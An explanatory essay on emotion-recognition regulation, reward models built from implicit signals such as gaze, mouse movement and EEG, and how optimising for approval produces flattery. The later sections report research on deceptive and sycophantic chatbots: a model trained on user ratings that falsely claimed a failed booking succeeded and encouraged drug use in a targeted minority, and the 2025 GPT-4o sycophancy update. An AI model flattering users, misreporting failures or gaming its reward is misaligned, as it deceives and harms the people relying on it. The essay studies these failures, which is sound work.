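Emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools is mostly legal, but the EU AI Act classes it as high-risk and requires deployers to tell people about it. The EU has postponed some of the Act's other requirements until 2027, according to Addicting Info's *The EU AI Act explained*.

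### Did institutions correct a bad measure?

Institutions may have given up these measures because they learned that they were poor. Another possibility is that people objected to surveillance, and the most visible uses ended while similar inferences continued elsewhere.

| Case | Stated reason | Role of validity evidence | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinhua headbands, 2019 | Concerns voiced online | None apparent | BrainCo won another school contract in 2023 |
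| British voice risk analysis, 2010 | No proof that it worked consistently | Decisive, alongside practical problems | Some councils carried on |
| HireVue's facial analysis, 2020 | Little added value, public concern | Made the feature easy to give up | Tone of voice stayed for a time, then went too |
| Microsoft's emotion inference, 2022–23 | Disputed science, privacy, misuse | Important, but can't explain the full list | Accessibility uses and landmarks remained |
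| EU workplace and school ban, 2025 | Weak science, intrusion, unequal power | One of several reasons | Call centres may still score callers |

The second reading fits more of the cases. Protest was decisive in Jinhua and probably at HireVue, and fear of misuse best explains Microsoft's full list. Only the British department stopped mainly because of how a system had performed in use, and councils could still use the software. Cogito's software kept its market even though the published evidence for its emotion scores was weak.

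The first reading still explains an important part of what happened. HireVue might have defended facial analysis for longer if it had contributed 30% of a model's predictive power. Visibility alone also can't easily explain why HireVue later stopped scoring tone of voice, since few applicants would have known the software did this. Without the research on faces, European lawmakers would have had to justify the ban entirely by concerns about privacy and power.

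The two readings differ most clearly on what should happen if the technology improves. If weak validity were the only objection, a company should be able to return to the market with better evidence. The ICO's warning allows for that, but the European ban contains no accuracy threshold, so proving that a detector works wouldn't make it legal in a classroom. That is reasonable if the main objection is to surveillance, because a detector that correctly reported an employee's boredom to a manager could harm the employee more than one that was no better than chance.

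A legal exemption also doesn't mean that a system measures more accurately. The EU requires drowsiness monitors that may miss more than half of drowsy episodes. Their exemption is still justified, because a mistaken warning does a driver little harm and a correct one could prevent a crash. The exemption for callers is harder to justify. A company may use the software on customers but not on its own agents, though the error rate is the same for both. A manager could even rank agents by how angry their callers sound, which would penalise whoever handles complaints. The guidelines warn against circumventing the ban but don't discuss this use of callers' scores.

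## How do reward models learn from human reactions?

Unlike the schools and employers that bought monitoring systems, AI developers collect human reactions to judge how well an AI model did, rather than to judge the person reacting. They usually show someone two answers and ask which one they prefer. Some researchers are now trying to infer the preference from mouse movements, gaze, faces or brain signals instead, which brings back many of the problems that headbands and emotion classifiers had.

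### From a comparison to a score

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model is normally a language model with a different final layer. A chatbot predicts the next word, whereas the reward model reads a question and an answer and produces a single number, the score *r*. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same question, with a note of which one a person preferred. Training adjusts the scores to fit those choices, using a formula that dates from 1952:

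P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The formula turns the difference of 1.5 into a probability of 0.82 that a person will prefer A. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so it is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if the person chose B. If the person chose B, training raises B's score and lowers A's, and the adjustment is about 4.5 times as strong as the opposite one it would make if the person had chosen A.

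The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction as 2.0 and 0.5, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself and doesn't show that someone is fairly satisfied.

The difference doesn't measure how strongly people feel, either. If 70% of people choose A, the best-fitting difference is about 0.85, whether they love A or barely prefer it. If everyone slightly prefers A, training keeps increasing the difference, because the formula reaches 100% only when the difference is infinite. Correcting a typo could therefore increase the reward more than a major improvement that 30% of people dislike. Some developers also ask how strong each preference is, but the basic formula doesn't use the answers.

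In the third step, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a few thousand human choices, and any mistakes the reward model makes, can influence millions of responses. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

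### Is the choice itself the target?

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues call the reward model a proxy for human judgement, but it isn't obvious which judgement they mean. On one view, it is the choice itself, because a developer may only want to predict which answer people will pick, as an election forecaster predicts votes. There is then no hidden state to measure, and the reward model is valid if it predicts choices. The developer still has to check that it predicts the right people's choices, because paid raters may choose differently from customers, and the same person may choose differently on another day.

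On another view, the choice is a proxy for something else, such as satisfaction, benefit or the judgement a person would reach after thinking it over. In that case, predicting choices well is not enough. A developer who cares about satisfaction could ask users about it after the conversation. One who cares about benefit needs evidence of results, such as whether the code ran or the student passed. One who cares about considered judgement could give people time and sources and see whether they still prefer the same answer.

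For example, someone might ask whether an investment is safe and get two answers. Answer A is reassuring, and answer B explains the fees. The person picks A, feels satisfied and loses money, then reads the contract and wishes they had picked B. A reward model that predicted A would be right about which answer the person picked and found satisfying, but wrong about which one would benefit them and which they would prefer on reflection.

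*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that longer responses often get higher scores. If people really do choose longer answers, a reward model that favours length is correctly predicting their choices. But as a measure of benefit, it may fail the discriminant test that Campbell and Fiske proposed, because padding an answer shouldn't raise its score.

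The same study shows how much a quick choice can differ from a considered one. Participants chose topics they had heard of but didn't know well, and the answers came from strong models that seldom made mistakes such readers would notice. Mistakes they didn't notice could hardly affect their choices. When Chang and colleagues later asked people to judge the quality of some answers, they told the judges to search the internet first because the errors were hard to spot at a glance.

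The first view is consistent and is enough for a developer who claims only to predict choices. But developers usually claim more. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, for instance, present their work as helping to align AI with human values, which commits them to something like the second view. On either view, a mouse movement or a brain signal is at best a proxy for the choice.

### The case for using reactions

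The signals can be arranged by how much deliberate judgement they involve:

| Signal | What the person does | What the developer has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Reads two answers and picks one | Whether the pick reflects quality or benefit |
| Thumbs up or down | Rates an answer if they feel like it | What everyone who gave no rating thought |
| Continued use | Asks another question, or comes back the next day | Whether the last answer helped or failed |
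| Mouse and gaze | Reads and scrolls | Whether a long look means interest or confusion |
| Face | Smiles, frowns or shakes their head | What the reaction is about, and whether it is approval |
| Brain signals | Nothing deliberate | What caused the signal, and whether it is good or bad |

Proponents of the later signals in this list argue that explicit ratings are too rare. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users click thumbs up or thumbs down, and earlier research suggesting that asking more often makes people less satisfied. The few who respond may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and that 1% of the satisfied and 6% of the dissatisfied give a rating. The developer receives 9 thumbs up and 6 thumbs down, so satisfaction appears to be 60% instead of 90%.

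Comparisons avoid that problem because developers pay people to make them, but this is expensive. In the driving study *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), three people needed about 10 hours to make 2,000 comparisons, or about 18 seconds per comparison. Comparisons also provide little detail. A choice between two long answers doesn't show which sentence decided it, while gaze could in principle show where the reader slowed down or gave up.

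People also react whether or not anyone collects their reactions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, point out that people scowl at robot vacuum cleaners and tell off automatic doors. The researchers expect a reaction to be less informative than a deliberate lesson of the same length, and harder to interpret, but argue that it requires no extra effort from the user. Search engines have relied on such feedback for decades, by learning from the links people click.

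This is a good argument for trying the idea, but clicks are a poor guide to how well it will work for chatbots, because people rarely click links in a chatbot's answer. Data on continued use is more plentiful but ambiguous. A user who sends five more messages may be interested, or may still be trying to get a usable answer to the first.

### Where people look and scroll

Readers look at some words longer than others, partly because those words take more effort. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues built GazeReward, which gives a reward model the reading time for each word as well as the text. They tested it on two public sets of human ratings with a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. In the best configurations, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 70.2% on one set (about 18 more correct pairs out of 416) and from 54.7% to 62.3% on the other (about 28 more out of 364).

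But the researchers used existing software to predict from the text how long a reader would look at each word, rather than recording anyone's gaze. The reward model already had the text, so the predictions can't have added any information about how the raters reacted. They may still have helped, because the software had learned from readers in other studies which words are difficult, and a reward model trained on about 6,000 pairs may not learn this from its own data. The system with gaze predictions was also slightly larger than the one without them. Replacing the predicted reading times with word lengths or random numbers would have shown whether gaze mattered.

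Adding predicted gaze to a different small model raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 60.5% on RewardBench, a separate test of reward models. The model started below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. *Improving Vision-LLMs with Human Cognitive Signals* (Lopez Cardona, Abadal and Arapakis) proposes a more direct experiment, which would record real gaze while people compare answers and then compare it with predicted gaze.

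Chang and colleagues recorded the real behaviour of 59 crowd workers as they chatted with language models on a website. About ten times a second, the site logged the position of the mouse and a webcam's estimate of where the worker was looking. In 695 cases, a worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better. Reward models given the question and both answers predicted these choices only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler model that wasn't given the wording of the answers reached 64% using mouse movements, gaze and the lengths of the texts.

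The true improvement is probably somewhat smaller, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements by looking at all the data, including the cases they later tested on, a form of data leakage. When they used every measurement, accuracy was 61%, still clearly above 55%.

Mouse data was more useful than gaze data. Accuracy fell to 61% without the mouse data and to 63% without the gaze data. One reason is that people have to keep the mouse over a long answer to scroll through it, so its position shows roughly what they are reading. With short answers, mouse and gaze were only weakly related. The usefulness of mouse data therefore depends on the size of the text box. If a designer made the box big enough to show the whole answer, much of the information could disappear even if users' opinions stayed the same, just as lane-centring makes steering useless for detecting drowsiness.

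Workers tended to read further into the answer they preferred, but people may also read on because an answer is confusing or because they are checking a claim that looks wrong. Layout affects gaze too. On average, workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right and concentrated on different parts of the text on each side. These patterns are hard to reconcile with Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' claim that eye tracking, unlike questionnaires, doesn't suffer from human biases.

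Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with DPO. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training:

| Source of the preferences | Match with workers' choices | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 100% by definition | 0.11 |
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
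| Mouse without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |

Training on predictions from the mouse data gave three times the gain of training on the workers' own choices, which is surprising if those choices were the target. Chang and colleagues think this is because each prediction came with a level of confidence, which let the training focus on clear cases. The workers' own choices had no confidence attached, so training on them required a slightly different method. The mouse data may also have smoothed out careless choices. The final scores came from a language model, so they measure quality by that model's standards rather than the workers'. In a small check on 30 prompts, people who had looked up the facts also judged that one of the models gave better answers after training on mouse and gaze data, mainly because the answers were more relevant.

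The mouse model can score an answer only after someone has read it, so it can't score the new answers a language model writes during reinforcement learning unless someone reads those too.

### Reading preferences from the brain

In principle, EEG could let people give feedback just by reading, which might help those who find it hard to type or use a mouse. Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, tested this with existing recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from film reviews. They trained a model to pick the preferred sentence in each pair:

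| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% |

The noise test, a useful control that many of the classroom studies lacked, shows that the EEG measurements were more useful than random numbers. But noise made the model worse, so the fairer measure is the gain over text alone, which is 3.6 percentage points. EEG from the same person reading a different sentence would have been an even better control.

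However, the readers never said which sentence they preferred. They read one sentence at a time and tried to judge whether the review was positive, negative or neutral. Harada and Oseki took labels from an existing dataset and counted a positive sentence as preferred to a neutral or negative one. A reader who enjoys a witty, scathing review would therefore count as preferring a bland, favourable one. At most, the EEG helped to detect a review's tone, which is easier to define than a preference but much less useful to a chatbot's developer.

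The researchers then trained a language model with these labels, and it learned to write more positive reviews, about as well as a model trained on human ratings of the same sentences. Given the start of a review, in which the reviewer asked whether anyone needed a 77-minute film on the subject, the trained model generated "Absolutely!"

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) is closer to the real task. Its 21 participants compared pairs of AI answers about images while researchers recorded their EEG. Adding the EEG to existing reward models did not improve them, although real EEG did better than noise. The EEG apparently carried some information about preferences, but not enough to add to what the reward models already extracted from the answers.

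### Watching a machine make mistakes

Robots and simulated vehicles offer an easier test than conversation because researchers can often define success. In a 2020 study of facial reactions, Cui and colleagues showed 17 people a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care, and the researchers knew exactly how good or bad each event was for them. The researchers told the viewers only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

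A network then learned to match movements of the face and head to the three events. It ranked the events better than chance in recordings it hadn't seen. Six of the researchers also tried to work out the ranking by watching the viewers' faces, but only one clearly beat chance.

Cui and colleagues accept that a smile can mean several things, even frustration. Their method doesn't need to name the emotion because it links the facial movement directly to the event. This avoids much of the dispute about what faces express, but it works only if people react the same way elsewhere. The viewers were alone in a room with nothing to do but watch the taxi. At home, someone watching a robot might scowl because of a phone call.

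EEG offers a more specific signal, the error-related potential, a change in brain activity shortly after someone notices a mistake. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used it to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. Software estimated the probability *p* that a person had seen an error, and the arm received a reward of 1 − *p* on top of rewards for success and penalties for collisions. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 0% without EEG and 54% with detailed, hand-designed rewards.

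The EEG, though, came from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment, and the software replayed their recordings during training. To be informative, the replay had to match the simulated arm's movements with suitable recordings, so the matching step did part of the human's job of judging the movements. The paper doesn't explain how the matching worked.

The arm also improved with recordings from people whose errors the software detected only slightly better than chance. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust. It could equally mean that the brain signals contributed little and that the arm benefited from any frequent reward. Replaying the same recordings in random order would have tested this, just as headbands with invented scores would have tested the effect of EEG in Jinhua.

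In a follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) varied the weight given to the EEG signal. The arm succeeded 22% of the time without EEG and 37% with a moderate weight, but only 14% with the heaviest weight, possibly because noise in the signal made it too cautious. In the earlier study, the heaviest weight had worked best. The two studies converted the signal into a reward differently, so their weights aren't directly comparable, but the conflicting results suggest that a developer can't know the right weight in advance.

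Zhuang and colleagues trained a simulated car using predicted brain responses, so its training didn't require a person. They first recorded EEG from volunteers in a virtual-reality simulator who were following a car that sometimes braked without warning. About 300 to 500 milliseconds after such an event, the EEG often shows a peak called the P3, which tends to be larger when something is surprising or demanding. The researchers trained a network to predict from the view of the road whether the peak would be strong, and it was 82% accurate. They then trained the simulated car to avoid situations in which the network predicted a strong response.

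The car scored 79 out of 100 for driving. A car trained on human comparisons of short clips scored 66, and one trained with neither scored 16. The score combines distance completed with a penalty for collisions, so it is useful evidence regardless of what the P3 measures. Crash statistics are useful for evaluating driver monitoring for the same reason.

The evidence that brain signals work better than comparisons is weaker. The scores varied widely (79 ± 31 against 66 ± 39), and the researchers trained only five cars of each kind, so the difference could easily be chance. The comparisons came from three people, while the EEG came from 20. Collecting the EEG didn't obviously take less effort. The 20 people each drove for 24 minutes in the braking task, about eight hours in total, not counting the time needed to fit 64 electrodes. The researchers recruited 32 people but left out 12 who felt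 sick or didn't engage with the task.

A driver can have a strong P3 while handling a hazard perfectly, and a pleasant surprise can cause one too, so a strong P3 doesn't necessarily signal disapproval. Penalising it makes sense when the main danger is a car braking ahead, but a chatbot trained in the same way might learn to avoid saying anything unexpected. Zhuang and colleagues could also have trained a network to recognise a braking car without EEG. If that had worked equally well, the brain signal would have been a needlessly difficult way to label danger.

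### Does the signal carry over to new people?

A company would want to train a system on some people and use it on everyone else. The studies differ in whether they tested this, and in what they treated as the right answer:

| Signal | Study | Reference label | Result for new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted gaze | Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Human ratings of answers | Not applicable, since no rater's gaze was used |
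| Mouse and gaze | Chang and colleagues | Workers' stated choices | None reported |
| EEG while reading | Harada and Oseki | Tone of the review | None; tested on new sentences |
| EEG while comparing | *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* | Preference labels | None in the abstract |
| Faces | Cui and colleagues | Points that set viewers' pay | 9 of 10 sessions beat a random policy |
| Error-related EEG | Kim and colleagues | Whether the robot made an error | Mostly 70–90% accuracy |
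| EEG while braking | Zhuang and colleagues | Strength of the P3 | None reported |
| Blood oxygen | Santaniello, Russell and colleagues | How well the agent performed | About chance |

The result for faces is encouraging, but the comparison was with a random policy, which is easy to beat. Error-related EEG has the strongest result for new people, probably because noticing a mistake is a brief, specific event. But this signal doesn't measure preference, because a user can dislike an answer that contains no mistake.

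According to the supplement to *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, the researchers in the braking study split the EEG data at random, so the same driver could appear in both training and test data. The mouse study probably has a similar overlap, since 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks. However, adding an input that identified which of the five most active workers was reading didn't improve the model's predictions, which is some evidence that it wasn't relying on recognising them.

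In the blood-oxygen study, *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), 25 people watched or controlled a robot arm and two simple video games while wearing a headband that shines infrared light into the forehead to track changes in blood flow. The computer player was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and the researchers trained software to tell from the headband data how well the game was going. They didn't ask whether the person approved, so someone who found a crash funny would still count as having seen a bad performance.

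For people whose data it had trained on, the software's average F1 score was 67% with two levels of performance and 46% with three. Guessing would give 50% and 33%. For new people, the scores fell to about 49% and 29%. Some of the higher scores may also have come from the same kind of leakage as in the EEG studies, because the software used overlapping windows of five to seven seconds.

Calibrating the software with a fifth of a new person's data raised the averages to about 55% and 41%. This is a real improvement, but it required correct labels, which the researchers could take from the game. A chatbot's developer has no such record of how good each answer was for a particular user. To calibrate a headband or a webcam, the developer would have to ask the user to rate answers, which implicit feedback was meant to avoid. The ratings might still be worth collecting if a few dozen were enough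 for months of use, but that would require the signal to stay stable from day to day.

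## What happens when a model is trained to win approval?

Each round of training on a reward changes an AI model so that high scores become more common. If flattery raises the score as much as good advice does, the model will produce more flattery, even if nobody at the company wanted it. A monitoring system, by contrast, only reads a signal. A headband that registers a clenched jaw as attention will repeat that error in every lesson, but it doesn't by itself make pupils clench their jaws.

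A signal can therefore be good enough for monitoring and still be unsafe to train on. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing a measure higher stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

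### The best of 16 answers

A small example shows what decides between help and harm. Suppose a user's approval of an answer, *R*, is the sum of its quality, *Q*, and its flattery, *F*:

R = Q + F

Quality and flattery vary independently from one answer to the next, following normal (bell-shaped) distributions with an average of zero. Quality has a variance of 1 and flattery a variance of 4. Approval is still a usable measure of quality. If someone picks two answers at random, the one with the higher approval is the better one about 65% of the time.

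The simplest way to optimise for approval is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. With 16 answers, the winner's approval is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.95 points. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that in a case like this the gain is split between quality and flattery in proportion to their variances, so quality gets a fifth (0.79 points) and flattery gets four fifths (3.16 points).

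Whether users benefit depends on how much the flattery harms them. If each unit of flattery does as much harm as *c* units of quality do good, the net gain is 0.79 − 3.16*c*, so users end up worse off when *c* is more than a quarter. Approval rises by 3.95 either way, so a developer who looks only at approval can't tell whether users are better or worse off.

This table compares three possible costs. All gains are relative to taking the first answer:

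| Answers to choose from | Quality | Flattery | Net gain, cost 0.2 per unit | Net gain, cost 0.3 per unit | Net gain, cost 0.05 × F² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 1.84 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 3.16 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.40 |
| 64 | 1.05 | 4.19 | 0.21 | −0.21 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 5.80 | 0.29 | −0.29 | −0.09 |

When each unit of flattery does the same harm, choosing from more answers either always helps or always hurts. In the last column, it helps at first and then hurts, because the harm grows with the square of the flattery, so small amounts do almost no harm. (Excessive bluntness, a negative *F*, is equally harmful.) A developer who tested this system with 16 answers would correctly conclude that it helps users, but with 1,000 answers it would leave them worse off than no selection.

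### Rare answers with enormous scores

Benefits can also rise and then fall for a reason unrelated to the harm flattery does. Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution but much more common in a heavy-tailed one, where strong selection picks them out.

Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 triggers a fault in the reward model that adds between 100 and 1,000 points, whatever the answer's quality. Among 16 answers, the chance that any triggers the fault is only 1.6%, so choosing the highest-scoring answer usually works as before. Among 5,000 answers, the chance is over 99%, and the highest-scoring answer is the one with the largest error. Its quality is only average, so choosing by score has almost no benefit.

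El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with normally distributed errors, the correlation between measure and goal falls extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the errors have heavier tails than the goal, the correlation among the top scorers can become negative. By their rough rule for such cases, selecting more strictly than the top half can be counterproductive when the overall correlation is 0.9, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

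These proofs mostly assume that the errors are unrelated to quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. In that example, an error distribution with lighter tails makes the goal fall faster, so the shape of the distribution alone doesn't determine whether optimisation is safe.

Developers usually try to limit the damage by penalising a model for drifting too far from its original answers. They measure the drift with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as the probabilities diverge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can get an enormous average reward from answers so rare that they hardly add to the drift, without becoming more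 useful.

But they found that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty lets the real benefit keep growing. The two public reward models they examined looked light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring. Both were fairly small, though, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality.

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall directly. Human judgements are expensive, so they had a large reward model play the part of the humans and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimised answers for a small model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the results fitted a simple formula:

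gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants estimated from the data. The gain peaks when *d* is α ÷ 2β and falls to zero at twice that value. The researchers chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then used it successfully to predict results for up to 60,000. Independent normal errors would have produced a steady rise, so something else must have caused the fall, such as errors with heavier tails or high-scoring answers unlike any the small model had learned from.

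That experiment is about the gap between a reward model and the approval it is trained to predict, while the flattery example is about the gap between approval and quality. Collecting more comparisons narrows only the first gap. Even with a reward model that predicted *R* perfectly, four fifths of the gain would come from flattery.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on approval increases it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training with a reward model.) For an idealised version of this training, they prove that:

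change in a behaviour = covariance(behaviour, e^(βr)) ÷ average of e^(βr)

Here *r* is the reward, β is the strength of the optimisation (not the constant in the previous formula), and the covariance and average are both calculated over the model's answers before training. A behaviour becomes more common if it already tends to occur in high-scoring answers. When optimisation is weak, the change is roughly β times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward. In the flattery example, that covariance is 1 for quality and 4 for flattery, which gives the same four-to-one split as choosing the best of 16.

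The formula is more general than the example because it doesn't require normal distributions or independence. Under it, the result of training also depends on how often the model agreed with users beforehand. If a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and training gives agreeing answers three times the weight of the others, agreement rises to 43%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would raise this to 3%.

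Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's preference for agreement to comparisons between an answer that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it. The strength of each preference matters, as well as how many comparisons each side wins. Suppose that in nine of ten such pairs, 60% of people choose the agreeing answer, and in the tenth, 99% choose the correction. Agreement wins nine pairs, but the average log-odds, which the standard preference formula responds to, slightly favours correction (−0.09).

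The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

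So the reward models favoured correction in most cases, which doesn't suggest that raters simply like flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, reach a similar conclusion from the human choices themselves. They used a language model to grade how far each answer in three public datasets agreed with the user, and whether agreement was appropriate. (In a check on 299 answers, the grader matched the majority view of three human judges 92% of the time.)

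| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users rating replies to their own questions | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

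Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. The table is consistent with this, although the datasets differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up ratings are especially risky, because the person giving them nearly always wrote the question.

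A weak preference in the data can also become a stronger one in the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran an experiment with an AI judge in place of people; they did not train on the human choices. They picked 20 values likely to reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write scoring instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

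For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small model with instructions that emphasised the value and another with instructions that emphasised its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the second, and after 1,000 steps the gap was 2.95 points. With 20 randomly chosen values, the first group agreed inappropriately more often for some values and less often for others.

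Not all sycophancy comes from training on approval. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without any further training. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

### Thumbs up for GPT-4o

Researchers had a warning about training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before the best-known failure. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on such ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether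 they really wanted to travel.

In therapy sessions simulated by Williams and colleagues, some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. This would be easy to miss, since a random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including none of those users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often showed little change. The researchers designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, so the results don't show how often real users would reward a chatbot for such encouragement.

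OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company released the update over 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, so that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version.

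The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A moderate change in weighting can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main signal subtracts 1 point for each unit of flattery and the thumbs ratings add 1.5. If the ratings carry 30% of the weight, each unit of flattery lowers the total reward by 0.25 points. If they carry 50%, it raises the reward by 0.25.

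Before the release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's usual offline evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality, but no evaluation that could influence a launch specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran its usual A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions with everyone else's, and people seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

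The A/B tests could hardly have revealed the problem, because they used the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If training on these ratings makes a model more flattering, and people rate flattery highly, the model will score better in the test. The tests of engagement software were circular in the same way, but this only inflated an accuracy figure. In the chatbot's case, the same mistakes also changed how it treated people.

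It is less certain that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were the main cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said changes to the model's memory and training data may have contributed. Neither of its accounts includes a comparison between the update and an otherwise identical model trained without those ratings.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help where the harm shows up within weeks, as when a user regrets following bad advice. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and someone can stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that never contradicts them. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

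### Good predictors that made bad targets

The most detailed public evidence from a commercial product comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators compared answers, and a preference model trained on their choices provided the main reward. The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, including whether someone would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within 10 minutes.

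In a small study, these two predictions agreed well with the preference model about which versions were better. In the terms that Campbell and Fiske used, this is convergent evidence, and a company choosing a dashboard might have stopped there. Yet Nie and colleagues concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as direct training targets, for four reasons:

| What users did | What the prediction rewarded |
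|---|---|
| Skipped the thumbs up for a useful clarifying question and gave it to the final answer | Long answers instead of questions |
| Gave a thumbs up at the end of a chat, amid thanks and good wishes | Flattery and farewells |
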